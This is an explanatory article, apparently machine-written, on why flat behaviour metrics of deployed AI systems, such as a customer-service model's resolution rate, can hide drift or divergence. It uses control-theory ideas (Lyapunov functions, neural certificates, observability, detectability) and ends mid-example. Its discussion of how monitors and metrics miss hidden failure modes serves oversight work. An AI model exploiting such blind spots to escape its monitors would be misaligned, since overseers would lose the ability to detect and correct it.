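# Why steady-looking behaviour metrics can hide divergence in deployed AI systems

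## What it means for behaviour to be steady, stable or converging

Organisations that deploy an AI system usually track metrics, which are numbers computed from measurements, such as the share of requests the system completes or the rate of complaints. They plot these week by week and investigate when one changes. People tend to call a system "stable" when its metrics are flat. The word has a narrower meaning in control theory, the branch of engineering and mathematics concerned with keeping things like aircraft and power grids at their intended operation. A stable system in this sense stays near its intended operation after a disturbance and, under a stronger definition, also returns to it. A flat metric can be good evidence of this kind of stability, but in some cases it is no evidence at all.

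Monitoring AI systems is a young practice with few settled methods. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. Practitioners at the workshops asked how to set a performance baseline, wanted thresholds for how much deviation should trigger a review, and said it was hard to track performance over long periods. Control theory has precise terms for many of these ideas.

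### State and metric

A company might let a language model answer its customers' questions and monitor only the weekly resolution rate, the share of conversations that the model resolved. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, for example, charges $0.99 for each resolution by its AI agent, Fin. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the last answer helped or leaves without asking for anything more. Intercom calls the second kind an "assumed resolution". It includes conversations that frustrated customers abandon, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person.

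The resolution rate is a metric, whereas the state is everything about the system and its surroundings that determines how it will behave next, whether or not anyone measures it. In their control textbook, Åström and Murray define the state as a collection of variables that "summarize the past" for predicting the future. A course handout from IIT Kanpur uses the standard example of a mass on a spring. The mass could be moving in either direction, so its position alone does not determine where it will be a moment later, and the state has to include its velocity too. For the customer-service model, the state includes the model's parameters and instructions, the help articles it consults, the mix of questions coming in, and the patience of the people asking them.

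In symbols, with x for the state, u for outside inputs and y for the metric:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)),  y(t) = h(x(t), u(t)).

The function f moves the system forward by one step, and h computes the number on the chart. The chart can hide changes in the system because h can give the same number for very different states. Suppose that in one week of March the model resolves 600 of 1,000 conversations, a rate of 60%, with 540 correct answers and 60 customers who gave up. In a week of September the rate is again 60%, but with 400 correct answers and 200 customers who gave up.

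The metric can also change when the behaviour does not. In mid-2026 Fin stopped counting conversations in which the agent was active but never had a chance to answer. In the company's worked example, Fin had been active in 750 conversations, had a chance to answer in 500 and resolved 250. The new definition raises the resolution rate from 33% to 50% for the same conversations.

Some customers have noticed the gap. Osmundsen (2026), in *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution*, asked Intercom to count people who open a new conversation within a chosen time after a supposed resolution, and Intercom marked the request as released that June. A second metric like this narrows the gap but does not close it. A user in the forum thread *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026) pointed out that Intercom deducts a resolution when the customer reopens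 the same conversation, but that this correction misses someone who sends an email three days later. Whether part of a system can safely go unmeasured depends on whether the system is detectable, meaning that anything the measurements do not show dies out by itself.

Nobody can write down the full state of a deployed language model. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) sketches how such a system might settle near a particular state. It does not claim that this happens, because the true state space and the rule that moves the system through it were inaccessible. That caution seems right. The definitions below are still useful because they show what one would have to know to make such a claim.

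### Bounded, stationary, stable

Let r be the reference behaviour, the state in which the system does what its operators intend, and let d(x(t), r) be the system's distance from r at time t.

A system is bounded if there is a number M such that its distance from r, d(x(t), r), is at most M for all t. This is a weak property because M can be arbitrarily large. It does not depend on the choice of r, since a system that stays within a fixed distance of one point also stays within a fixed, possibly different, distance of any other point.

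In statistics, a process is stationary if its pattern of variation does not depend on the date. Formally, for any times t₁, …, tₙ and any shift s, the values x(t₁), …, x(tₙ) have the same joint probability distribution as x(t₁+s), …, x(tₙ+s). The definition does not include the reference behaviour, so a model that gives wrong refund advice at random in 20% of cases, every week for ever, is stationary.

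The other two definitions go back to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, whose thesis on the stability of motion dates from 1892. They concern an equilibrium, a state the system stays in if it starts there and nothing disturbs it. The reference behaviour r is Lyapunov stable if the system stays near r whenever it starts near enough: for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that d(x(0), r) < δ implies d(x(t), r) < ε for all t ≥ 0. UTSA's *Lyapunov Stability Analysis 1* (2017), a set of lecture slides, presents this as a game. An adversary picks a radius ε, and the designer has to find a radius δ such that every path starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it. The system is stable if the designer can always do this. The slides call the property weak because the system only has to stay near the equilibrium and need never return to it.

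The reference behaviour r is asymptotically stable if it is Lyapunov stable and the system also converges to r from every starting state sufficiently close to it, meaning that d(x(t), r) → 0 as t → ∞. The starting states from which the system converges to r make up the region of attraction, which may be small. Engineers commonly prove asymptotic stability with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that decreases along every path.

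The system e(t+1) = a·e(t), where e(t) is the distance from r, shows how these differ. With a = 0.5, a push to distance 8 is followed by distances of 4, 2, 1 and so on towards zero, which is asymptotic stability. With a = 1, the system stays wherever the push left it. It is Lyapunov stable but has no restoring force, meaning no tendency to move back. With a = 1.01, the system is unstable but can look steady for a long time. If it starts at distance 0.001, the distance grows by only 0.00001 in the first step. It reaches just 0.0027 after 100 steps, but about 21 after 1,000.

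Stability concerns how a system responds to a disturbance, so low variance alone does not establish it. A record that contains no disturbance holds very little information about stability. For example, a pendulum balanced exactly upright on its pivot produces a flat record until something disturbs it. Conversely, a system with a strong restoring force in noisy surroundings may be stable even though its record is jagged.

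Recent work on the reliability of AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, makes a similar distinction. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates consistency, whether a system behaves the same way when run repeatedly under identical conditions, from robustness, how it behaves when conditions change. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability for systems that retain memory or act on the outside world. A team that measures only consistency has not measured recoverability, which is the closest of the three to what control theorists mean by stability.

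### A quantity that slows down for ever and never stops

A small rate of change is no better a guide. The simplest counterexample is the natural logarithm, x(t) = ln t. From one step to the next it grows by about 1/t, which shrinks towards zero. Its variance within any window of fixed length shrinks too. Over a window of W steps around a large t the curve is almost a straight line with slope 1/t, and evenly spaced points along such a line have a standard deviation of about W/(t√12). For a window of 100 steps:

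| Time t | Step size | Standard deviation in the window | Value of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.029 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0029 | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00029 | 11.5 |

The value in the last column grows without limit, but anyone judging by the middle columns would conclude, with more confidence at each check, that the system is settling. Between t = 1,000 and t = 10,000 the value rises by 2.3, roughly 800 times the standard deviation in the later window.

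The function x(t) = 1 − 1/t converges to 1 because its steps, each about 1/t², add up to a finite total. Steps of 1/t also shrink to zero, but their sum grows without limit. A chart of recent changes shows the steps but not their sum. Even a bounded quantity whose steps shrink to zero can fail to converge. For example, sin(ln t) keeps swinging between −1 and 1 forever, with each swing taking longer than the last.

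Jamshidi (2026) makes this inference in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, a study of groups of language models that read and revise one another's answers. The paper defines an agent's "reasoning drift" as the distance between its outputs in consecutive rounds, and states that the reasoning converges towards a stable state when this distance goes to zero. As a general claim, that is false for the reason just given. An agent whose successive answers barely differ may well have settled, and Jamshidi warns that agents with low drift can still be converging on a shared falsehood. But the experiments ran for only five rounds, so they cannot show what happens in the limit.

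The "Agent Stability Index" in *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) is based partly on how little an agent's behaviour changes. It combines twelve measures, each scaled so that 1 is perfect stability, over rolling windows of 50 interactions, and signals drift when the score stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows. The measures include variation in reply length and the change in tool use between windows. The index also takes some account of distance from the intended behaviour, since it uses the first 20 interactions as a baseline and includes how often a human has to step in. Still, a system that gave bad answers of constant length, using the same tools in the same order, would keep much of its score. The results come from simulated workflows, so the paper is better read as an example of how people use the word "stability" than as evidence about real agents.

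### Three failures behind a flat chart

Drift is a persistent movement of behaviour in one direction, and when it is slow, behaviour can look steady. (*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) also uses the word for variation between repeated runs of the same prompt, which need not have a direction.) Suppose a customer-service model's resolution rate starts near 60% and falls by 0.1 percentage points a week. With 1,000 conversations a week, chance alone gives the weekly figure a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so comparing one week with the last won't reveal the fall. After a year, the rate is about five points lower, and a comparison with a fixed baseline, such as the week the company approved the system, is much more likely to show it. But if the rate counts customers who give up as resolved, and their number rises as fast as the number of correct answers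 falls, the rate stays the same and comparing it with a baseline won't reveal the change.

A sudden change can also leave the metric untouched. Say the company shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14 and nobody updates the help article. From that day the model gives a wrong answer to every customer who asks about refunds. They thank it and leave, and each of them counts as a confirmed resolution. The model has diverged from the reference behaviour because the reference changed while the model stayed the same. Searching the resolution rate more closely for gradual trends would not reveal this, since the rate has neither a trend nor a jump.

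The remaining failure is convergence to the wrong behaviour, where the system has a restoring force and settles, but not at r. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured a case of this. They ran language models through multi-turn conversations and at each turn compared the model's probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of one) with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, which had access to the user's original goal. They measured the distance between the two as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions Q and P, this is the sum over all outcomes y of Q(y)·log(Q(y)/P(y)), which is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities when outcomes come from Q. It is zero only when the distributions are identical, has no upper limit, and generally changes if Q and P swap places.

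In a task where the user's instructions increasingly conflicted with the original ones, the KL divergence fluctuated over eight turns around a different level for each model: about 15 for LLaMA-3.1-70B, 17.5 for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 0.7 for GPT-4.1 itself. (The last figure is odd, as the paper elsewhere reports GPT-4.1's divergence from itself as below 0.05.) Dongre and colleagues also regressed the change at each turn on the current distance and interpreted a negative slope as a sign of a restoring force. They conclude that drift in conversation is a controllable equilibrium rather than an inevitable decay.

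Eight turns is a short record for a claim about equilibrium, but even if the claim holds, the KL divergence can settle far from zero, where the intended behaviour lies. The paper's bound limits only how far the divergence can be from the level at which it settles. Some distance from zero is unavoidable in any noisy system. If the restoring force removes a fifth of the displacement at each turn and random disturbances have a standard deviation of 1, the displacement varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1.7, which is the noise floor. If a constant push of 3 per turn in one direction is added, the same system settles around 15, because a fifth of 15 is 3. It still returns to that level after each disturbance, so an operator who tests only whether it returns to where it was will pass it. Reminding the models of the goal lowered the estimated level from 20.4 to 17.6 for LLaMA-3.1-8B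 in the realistic customer conversations, which is still far from zero.

"It has converged" is therefore an incomplete statement. It needs to specify a target, because systems can converge to the wrong place, and how distance from that target is measured, because the length of replies may settle while their accuracy does not. Dongre and colleagues caution that their KL divergence is a proxy and not a measure of correctness, and they added ratings from a second model for that reason. The statement also needs a time horizon. If the logarithm above stood for some harm with a tolerable limit of 8, it would cross that limit at step 2,981, so a service that closed at step 2,000 would stay within the limit but a permanent one would not. For the customer-service model, a claim complete enough to test might be that, in a random sample of 200 answers a week, the share that departs from current company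 policy will fall below 3% within four weeks of any policy change and stay there for the following year.

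## How a Lyapunov function proves convergence, and how one is found for a learned controller

A record of past behaviour shows how a system responded to the disturbances that occurred, but a proof of convergence has to cover every starting state in a region, including states the system has never visited. Lyapunov's method does this by showing that a condition holds for a single step from every state in the region, without following any path to its end.

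### The conditions, and a system that has a cliff

Put the target at zero and write one step of the system as x(t+1) = f(x(t)), where f includes the controller if there is one. A Lyapunov function for a region D around the target is a continuous function V of the state such that

- V(0) = 0,
- V(x) > 0 for every other x in D,
- V(f(x)) − V(x) < 0 for every x in D except 0.

V behaves like height above the bottom of a valley. The square of the distance from the target is a common choice, but many other functions work, and with some of them the distance may grow for a few steps as long as V falls. Engineers often work in continuous time, where the last condition is that V's rate of change along the path, ∇V(x)·f(x), is negative.

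Take the system x(t+1) = 0.5x + x³ with V = x². One step multiplies x by 0.5 + x², so V changes by x²((0.5 + x²)² − 1). That is negative, for x other than zero, exactly when x² < 0.5, or |x| < 0.707. Here are two paths that start on either side of this limit, with the change in V over the following step:

| Step | Path from 0.70 | Change in V | Path from 0.72 | Change in V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
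| 0 | 0.700 | −0.010 | 0.720 | +0.019 |
| 1 | 0.693 | −0.019 | 0.733 | +0.041 |
| 2 | 0.679 | −0.035 | 0.761 | +0.095 |
| 3 | 0.653 | −0.060 | 0.821 | +0.255 |
| 4 | 0.605 | −0.091 | 0.964 | +0.966 |
| 5 | 0.524 | −0.110 | 1.377 | +8.974 |

In the first step, the state moves by 1% on one path and 2% on the other, so both would look flat on most charts, even though one path converges to zero and the other diverges to infinity. The sign of the change in V already distinguishes them at that step.

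A rise in V proves divergence here because, above 0.707, every step multiplies x by a number greater than 1, and that number keeps growing. In general, a rise is weaker evidence, since V may just be a bad choice. Failing to find a V doesn't prove instability either. Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo found a system of two short equations that converges from every starting state but has no polynomial Lyapunov function. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) use it in *Hyperlyve* as a test case for neural Lyapunov functions.

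### Why a sublevel set estimates the region of attraction

A quantity can fall at every step without converging to zero, as 1 + 1/t does. The proof therefore also needs a sublevel set of V, which is the set of all states where V is at most some number c. Here c is chosen so that the set is closed, bounded and entirely inside D.

A path that starts in the sublevel set cannot leave it, because V would have to rise above c. Along the path V keeps falling but cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit L. Suppose L were positive. Then the path would stay forever in the band where V lies between L and c. This band is closed and bounded and does not contain the target, so V would drop by at least some fixed amount m > 0 at every step. After more than c/m steps V would be negative, which is impossible. So L is zero and the path converges to the target.

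The argument also gives an upper bound on how long convergence takes. In the cubic system, V drops by at least 0.00975 a step while it is between 0.1 and 0.49, so a path from 0.70 takes at most 40 steps to bring V down to 0.1, though it actually takes seven.

The safe set is a sublevel set of V that lies inside D, not the whole of D. Suppose the state has two parts, x₁ and x₂, with V = x₁² + x₂², and someone has checked that V falls throughout the square D where both parts lie between −1 and 1. From (0.9, 0.9), where V is 1.62, the system might jump to (1.2, 0), where V is 1.44. V has fallen, but the state is now outside the square, where V's behaviour has not been checked. A path that starts inside the disc V < 1 cannot leave the square, because V keeps falling and the disc lies inside the square. The disc is therefore an estimate of the region of attraction, and this estimate excludes the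 corners of the square.

The sublevel set can be much smaller than the region where V is known to fall. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) checked that V falls throughout a square of area 576 for an inverted pendulum, whose state is its angle and angular velocity. To find a safe c, they widened the square until it held every state the pendulum could reach in one step, and took c just below the smallest value of V in the added margin. The sublevel set had an average area of 132, or 23% of the square, with their best network design, and 50 with another.

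The size of the estimated region of attraction depends heavily on V. Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026), in *SCORE*, ran one checking method on two candidate functions V for the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system whose true region of attraction is known. The method accepted 83% of the true region with one candidate and 37% with the other. A small certified region may therefore be due to a poor choice of V rather than a fragile system.

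### Training the controller and V together

For a system with a few simple equations, an engineer can often guess V. For other systems, the usual approach was to search among polynomials. In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) instead trained a neural network as V alongside the controller, and used a solver to check the conditions at every state in the region except a tiny ball around the target. Most later work on neural certificates starts from their procedure.

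They begin with a standard controller, the linear-quadratic regulator, which engineers compute from a linear approximation of the system near the target. V begins as a network with random weights. Training then adjusts both to reduce what they call the Lyapunov risk, computed from N sampled states:

(1/N) Σ [max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, V̇(xᵢ))] + V(0)²

Here V̇ is the rate of change of V along the path. Each term penalises a violation of one condition. When the risk is zero, the conditions hold at the samples but may still fail between them. A second program, the falsifier, searches the region for a counterexample, a state where V is not positive or does not fall. If it finds one, training resumes with that state added to the data. The loop ends when the falsifier proves that no counterexample exists.

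The cubic system shows why the search for a certificate has to include the controller. A certificate for |x| ≤ 0.8 would have to cover the equilibrium at √0.5, about 0.707. V cannot fall at a state that doesn't move, so retraining V will never remove this counterexample. Adding a controller that subtracts 0.5x at each step changes the system to x(t+1) = x³, and V = x² then falls for all nonzero x with |x| < 1.

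Running a full solver after every round of training is slow. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) uses gradient search instead, starting from sampled states and moving each one in the direction that makes the violation worse. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also search this way during training and use the solver only for the check at the end of each round. They report that training both networks from random weights often fails, so they first train the controller to imitate a linear-quadratic regulator. They also build some of their networks so that V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere whatever the weights, so for those networks they only have to verify that V decreases.

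Gradient search can find counterexamples but cannot rule them out, and simulation has the same weakness. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) train a controller and its V in two stages. The first shapes both using simulated paths, and the second removes counterexamples. When they left out the second stage for a cart balancing a pole, every run passed the simulation test, in which sampled paths had to converge, but no run passed formal verification. With both stages, every run passed both tests. A controller can therefore look fully convergent in simulation while its V fails at states that nobody sampled. Paths from those states may still converge, but this V cannot prove that they do.

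### Checking every state at once

A verifier can cover infinitely many states with a finite calculation by bounding V over whole blocks of states. In the cubic system, for example, if the current state is between 0.60 and 0.66, the next state is at most 0.6175. V is therefore at least 0.36 before the step and at most 0.381 after it. These bounds allow V to rise by up to 0.021, so they don't prove that V falls, although it does fall throughout the interval. If the interval is split at 0.63, the same arithmetic shows that V falls by at least 0.041 on the left half and at least 0.015 on the right.

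Three kinds of tool automate this.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a logical formula has a solution. Chang and colleagues gave the solver dReal a formula stating that x violates a condition. If dReal finds no solution, that result is reliable. If it returns a solution, x may only come close to violating the condition, because dReal allows a small numerical error. This adds some training but doesn't compromise the proof.

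Mixed-integer programming suits networks built from ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The verifier divides the region into cells and assigns a yes-or-no variable to each neuron that could be on or off within a cell. It then computes an upper bound on the change in V in that cell. If the bound is negative, V decreases everywhere in the cell.

Bound-propagation verifiers such as α,β-CROWN compute upper and lower bounds layer by layer through the network, and split a block of inputs when its bounds are too loose. Li and colleagues extended α,β-CROWN to handle the derivatives that continuous-time systems require. On a two-dimensional pendulum, the extended verifier finished in 3.6 seconds, compared with 1,480 seconds for dReal.

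Loose bounds remain the main obstacle. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) notes that interval methods often give useless bounds over large regions, and tightens them with higher derivatives of V. Each block then takes longer to check, but far fewer blocks need checking. Yarbrough and colleagues divide the region along the lines where ReLU neurons switch on or off. Within each piece V is linear, so only the system's own equations need bounding. Their tool can also return a counterexample from every piece that fails. For one early candidate, it found the first counterexample in about two seconds and another 220 in the next nine seconds.

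All of these tools have trouble close to the target. The change in V is zero at the target and nearly zero around it, so rounding errors and loose bounds hide its sign. Most verifiers therefore leave out a small neighbourhood of the target. According to Yarbrough and colleagues, its radius is about 0.01 in one dReal-based tool and 0.000001 in theirs. Ledesma Martin and Pauli point out that a certificate that omits this neighbourhood can at best show that the system gets close to the target and stays close. That is enough for many purposes. A separate proof for the neighbourhood can establish full convergence. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, build V so that algebra alone proves it decreases inside a small ball, and use dReal outside it. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural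 Networks* (2026) splits the proof in a similar way.

### What researchers have certified so far

| Work | System | State variables | What the check established | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Inverted pendulum, strong motor | 2 | Region of attraction, average area about 2,950 | 3.6 s |
| Li and colleagues | Cart balancing a pole | 4 | Region of attraction, average volume about 306 | 76,443 s (21 hours) |
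| Li and colleagues | Drone moving in a vertical plane | 6 | Paths never leave the set V ≤ 0.2 | 209,504 s (58 hours) |
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | Inverted pendulum | 2 | Region of attraction, average area about 820 after enlarging the checked square | 259 s, including training |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Robot arm with two joints | 4 | V falls throughout a box with every variable within ±π/8 | 143 s (3,194 s with training) |

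The two pendulum areas are only roughly comparable. The motors are equally strong relative to the pendulum's weight and length, but Li and colleagues treat time as continuous, whereas Ledesma Martin and Pauli use steps of 0.05 seconds. The hours needed for four and six variables are more informative. For the planar drone, Li and colleagues could certify only that paths starting in a certain set stay there, not that they converge. They had no proof for a drone with 12 state variables. All of the more than a million paths they simulated for it converged, but a longer gradient search could often still find states where V did not fall.

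Yarbrough and colleagues' method is much faster on the robot arm, where α,β-CROWN didn't finish within an hour. Their check guarantees convergence only from a sublevel set that fits inside the box, apart from the tiny hole at the target. An arm at the edge of the box that is still moving outwards leaves the box immediately, as in the example of the square above. Their claim that the arm is stable throughout the box is therefore too strong, as is the advantage they claim over methods that certify only a sublevel set.

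Faster tools will help, but Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking whether a ReLU network is a Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to confirm once found, but every known method of ruling out all counterexamples takes exponential time in the worst case. They did certify an epidemic model with ten state variables, and the check took about three seconds, so the worst case is not the typical one.

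Zanotta and colleagues give up certainty to avoid the worst case. Their method samples states where V̇ is high, fits a statistical distribution to the largest values found, and uses it to estimate an upper limit on V̇ for the states it did not sample. With ten minutes per task, it accepted a system with 500 state variables, while the best exact method they tried could handle only 20. But the 500-variable system was linear, and ordinary algebra directly yields a Lyapunov function for a stable linear system. The stated confidence of 99.99% also depends on the sampling having explored the region well enough, and the researchers acknowledge that a finite sample cannot in general confirm this.

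### With noise, the guarantee is a floor

A deployed system faces new disturbances at every step, so V cannot fall every time. The usual replacement is a condition on its average:

E[V(t+1)] ≤ (1 − a)·V(t) + b, with 0 < a ≤ 1 and b ≥ 0,

where V(t) is short for V(x(t)) and E is the expected value given the current state. The number a measures the restoring force and b the disturbance that arrives at each step. Applying the condition t times gives

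E[V(t)] ≤ (1 − a)ᵗ·V(0) + b·(1 + (1 − a) + … + (1 − a)ᵗ⁻¹).

The first term shrinks to zero and the sum in brackets approaches 1/a, so the right-hand side approaches b/a. This limit is the noise floor, in units of V. The condition guarantees that the average of V ends up no higher than the floor, but it doesn't guarantee convergence to zero when b is positive.

The noisy conversation example from the previous section, which loses a fifth of its displacement at each turn, fits this form. If V is the squared displacement, its expected next value is 0.64V + 1, so a = 0.36 and b = 1. The floor is 2.78, and its square root is the 1.7 given earlier.

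The variant with a constant push, which settles around 15, also satisfies the condition, with a = 0.2 and b = 46. The floor, b/a, is then 230, whose square root is again about 15. A system that settles in the wrong place can therefore pass a test of this form, so someone has to decide in advance how large a value of b/a is tolerable.

Even a low floor limits only the average at any one time, so occasional large excursions can still happen. If the condition holds only in a limited region, one of these excursions may carry the system out of that region. The cubic system has this problem, since a push past 0.707 makes it escape.

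Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025), in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, bound this risk. If V falls on average everywhere in the sublevel set V < c except at the target, a path that starts at x₀ stays in the set and converges to the target with probability at least 1 − V(x₀)/c. When V(x₀) is a tenth of c, that probability is at least 90%. They obtain full convergence because they assume that the noise vanishes at the target. That assumption is reasonable for some physical systems, but a customer-service model keeps receiving odd questions however well it behaves, so a positive b is more realistic for that kind of system.

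### What every certificate assumes

Every certificate described so far is a theorem about f, a set of equations that somebody wrote down. For the pendulum, the cart and the robot arm, those equations come from known laws of mechanics. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, deal with systems whose equations are unknown, but they assume that the true equations are a combination of functions from a known list, that the data are varied enough to determine the coefficients, and that the target is a known equilibrium. Nobody has such a list for a language model talking to customers, because the next state depends on what the customers do as well as on the network.

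The target has to be an equilibrium, and even specialists can get this wrong. Li and colleagues found that the code Chang and colleagues released for a vehicle following a curved path forced the steering to zero when the vehicle was exactly on the path. A vehicle has to keep steering to stay on a curve, so the target was not an equilibrium and the guarantee did not apply. For a customer-service model, the equilibrium is unclear. The questions change every day, so the target would have to be a set of acceptable states or a distribution over them, and someone would have to define it precisely enough to compute V.

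Computing V also requires knowing the state. Certificates can sometimes use measured outputs instead, but only if those outputs contain enough information about the unmeasured variables. A robot arm with two joints has four state variables, and sensors can measure all of them. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model by current standards, the internal representation of a single token has 4,096 numbers at each layer. The company running the model could record these, but it has no comparable access to its customers' beliefs or patience.

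A certificate also applies only to the system that was checked. If the coefficient in the cubic system rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the region of attraction shrinks from |x| < 0.707 to |x| < 0.632. A trajectory starting at 0.65, which the old certificate covered, now diverges. Companies frequently change their language models' instructions, help articles and weights, and each change calls for a new certificate or a way to check the conditions while the system runs.

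Finally, the disturbances must stay within the limits the proof allows. Suppose a constant push is added to the cubic system at every step, starting from zero. With a push of 0.13, the state settles near 0.34. With a push of 0.14, it appears to settle for a while, rising only from 0.37 to 0.44 between steps 12 and 28, but it passes 0.707 at step 41 and is above 10,000 by step 46. An engineer can often limit the force of the wind on a drone, but it is much harder to limit what people will type into a text box, particularly when some of them are trying to make the model misbehave.

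An operator could still write a small model of a few aggregate quantities, such as the error rate and the backlog of complaints, and certify that model. The proof would be sound for the model, but whether it also held for the deployed service would depend on how well the model predicted the service's behaviour after a disturbance. The operator would need data from the service to check this.

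## When a flat metric says something about the whole system

To check a Lyapunov condition, an engineer needs the state, but the operator of a deployed system usually has only a metric. Suppose the state has a visible part x₁ and a hidden part x₂, and the metric y depends only on the visible part:

x₁(t+1) = 0.5·x₁(t),  x₂(t+1) = 1.01·x₂(t),  y(t) = x₁(t).

If each step is a day, the visible part halves daily and the hidden part grows by 1%.

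| Day | Metric y | Hidden part x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.0098 | 1.10 |
| 100 | below 10⁻²⁹ | 2.70 |
| 365 | effectively 0 | 37.8 |

The metric y converges to zero, as it would if the whole system converged to zero. No statistical test on y could reveal the difference, because the record of y is identical whether x₂ starts at 0, 1 or 1,000. The operator can learn about x₂ only by measuring something else or knowing the rule that x₂ follows.

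### Modes that the output does not show

Control courses warn students about this. *Beware of Pole-Zero Cancellations!!*, a lecture slide from the University of Illinois, gives what it calls a "really bad" model of a simple system:

ẋ₁ = −3x₁ + u,  ẋ₂ = 100x₂,  y = x₁.

The dot means rate of change. The hidden part grows in proportion to e^(100t), so it increases by a factor of about 22,000 in a tenth of a unit of time. The hidden part is unaffected by the input u and has no effect on the output.

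Engineers often describe a system by its transfer function, a formula in a variable s for how the output responds to inputs when the system starts at rest. For this model, the transfer function is (s − 100)/((s + 3)(s − 100)). The factor s − 100, the only trace of the unstable part, cancels and leaves 1/(s + 3), which describes a stable system. An engineer who tested the model by feeding it inputs and watching its output would find nothing wrong, whatever inputs they chose.

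A companion slide, *Pole-Zero Cancellations and Stability*, adds that the hidden dynamics may also be harmless, and that the transfer function doesn't show whether they are. It therefore defines a system as internally stable when every eigenvalue of A, the matrix that moves the state forward, has a negative real part. Each eigenvalue is the growth rate of a mode, a pattern in the state that grows or shrinks on its own. The example has modes with rates −3 and 100, and the positive rate makes it internally unstable.

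### Observable and detectable systems

A system is observable if a long enough record of its inputs and outputs determines its state. A linear system x(t+1) = A·x(t), y(t) = C·x(t) with n state variables is observable exactly when the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n. This means that every non-zero starting state produces a non-zero output in at least one of the first n time steps.

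In the two-part system, C is (1, 0) and CA is (0.5, 0), so x₂ never affects the metric. If the metric were the sum x₁ + x₂, the rows would be (1, 1) and (0.5, 1.01), and two readings would be enough to recover both quantities. From the same start, the metric is 11 on day 0 and 6.01 on day 1, which gives x₂ = (6.01 − 0.5·11)/0.51 = 1. An operator can therefore recover two quantities from a single daily number if the quantities evolve differently and the operator knows both rules. Noise makes this harder, since an error of 0.1 in each reading can move the estimate of x₂ by almost 0.3.

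Few operators need to know the whole state. Often the weaker property of detectability is enough, which means that whatever they cannot see dies out by itself. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, explain it with an observer, a simulation that receives the same inputs as the real system. At each step the observer compares its predicted output with the real output and corrects its estimate of the state. The designer can choose how strongly to correct, but no choice affects the error in the unobservable modes, because those modes do not affect the output. The designer can therefore make the estimate converge to the true state if and only if all the unobservable modes are stable, which is the condition for a linear system to be detectable.

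If an observer's initial estimate of x₂ in the two-part system is off by 1, it is off by 37.8 after a year. If x₂ shrank by 1% a day instead of growing, the system would still not be observable, but it would be detectable, and the error after a year would be 0.026. Both versions produce the same metric, so a chart of that metric can't show whether the system is detectable. Detectability depends on the system's rules, and evidence for it has to come from knowing the mechanism or from an experiment that displaces the hidden part and then measures it directly.

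### Bounding the state from measurements

For a linear system, detectability means that if the output stays at zero, the state goes to zero. Real metrics are small rather than exactly zero, and in a nonlinear system a small metric doesn't guarantee a small state. For example, suppose a state x grows by 1% a day and the metric is y = x/(1 + x²). This system meets the condition, because the metric is zero only when the state is zero. But the metric is 0.099 when x is 0.1, peaks at 0.5 when x is 1, and is back at 0.099 when x reaches 10, about 463 days after x was 0.1. The metric then keeps falling towards zero as the state diverges. Complaint counts could behave like this if poor service first annoys customers and then drives them away.

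Krichman, Sontag and Wang, in *Input-Output-to-State Stability*, study a condition that rules this out. With |x| for the distance of the state from a target at zero, it requires

|x(t)| ≤ max{ β(|x(0)|, t), γ₁(largest |u| so far), γ₂(largest |y| so far) }.

The term β depends on the starting point and shrinks to zero over time. The functions γ₁ and γ₂ are zero at zero and increase from there. So if inputs and outputs have stayed small, the state must eventually be small too. The complaint-like system fails this condition because its output y never exceeds 0.5 while its state x can grow without limit.

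Their main theorem, for systems of differential equations with finitely many state variables, is that this property holds exactly when there is a smooth function V that grows with |x| and satisfies

dV/dt ≤ −α(|x|) + σ₁(|u|) + σ₂(|y|),

where α, σ₁ and σ₂ are also increasing functions that start at zero. An ordinary Lyapunov function has to fall everywhere in its region. This V may rise while the output is large, since the operator can then see the trouble, but it has to fall when the state is far from the target and the inputs and outputs are small. The hard part of the proof was to show that every system with the property has such a V. A search for V therefore excludes no system that deserves to pass, although the search itself may fail.

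The theorem also shows that both conditions are equivalent to the existence of a state-norm estimator, a calculation that uses only inputs and outputs and eventually gives an upper bound on the size of the state. Suppose the hidden part of a system obeys

|x₂(t+1)| ≤ 0.9·|x₂(t)| + 0.5·|y(t)|.

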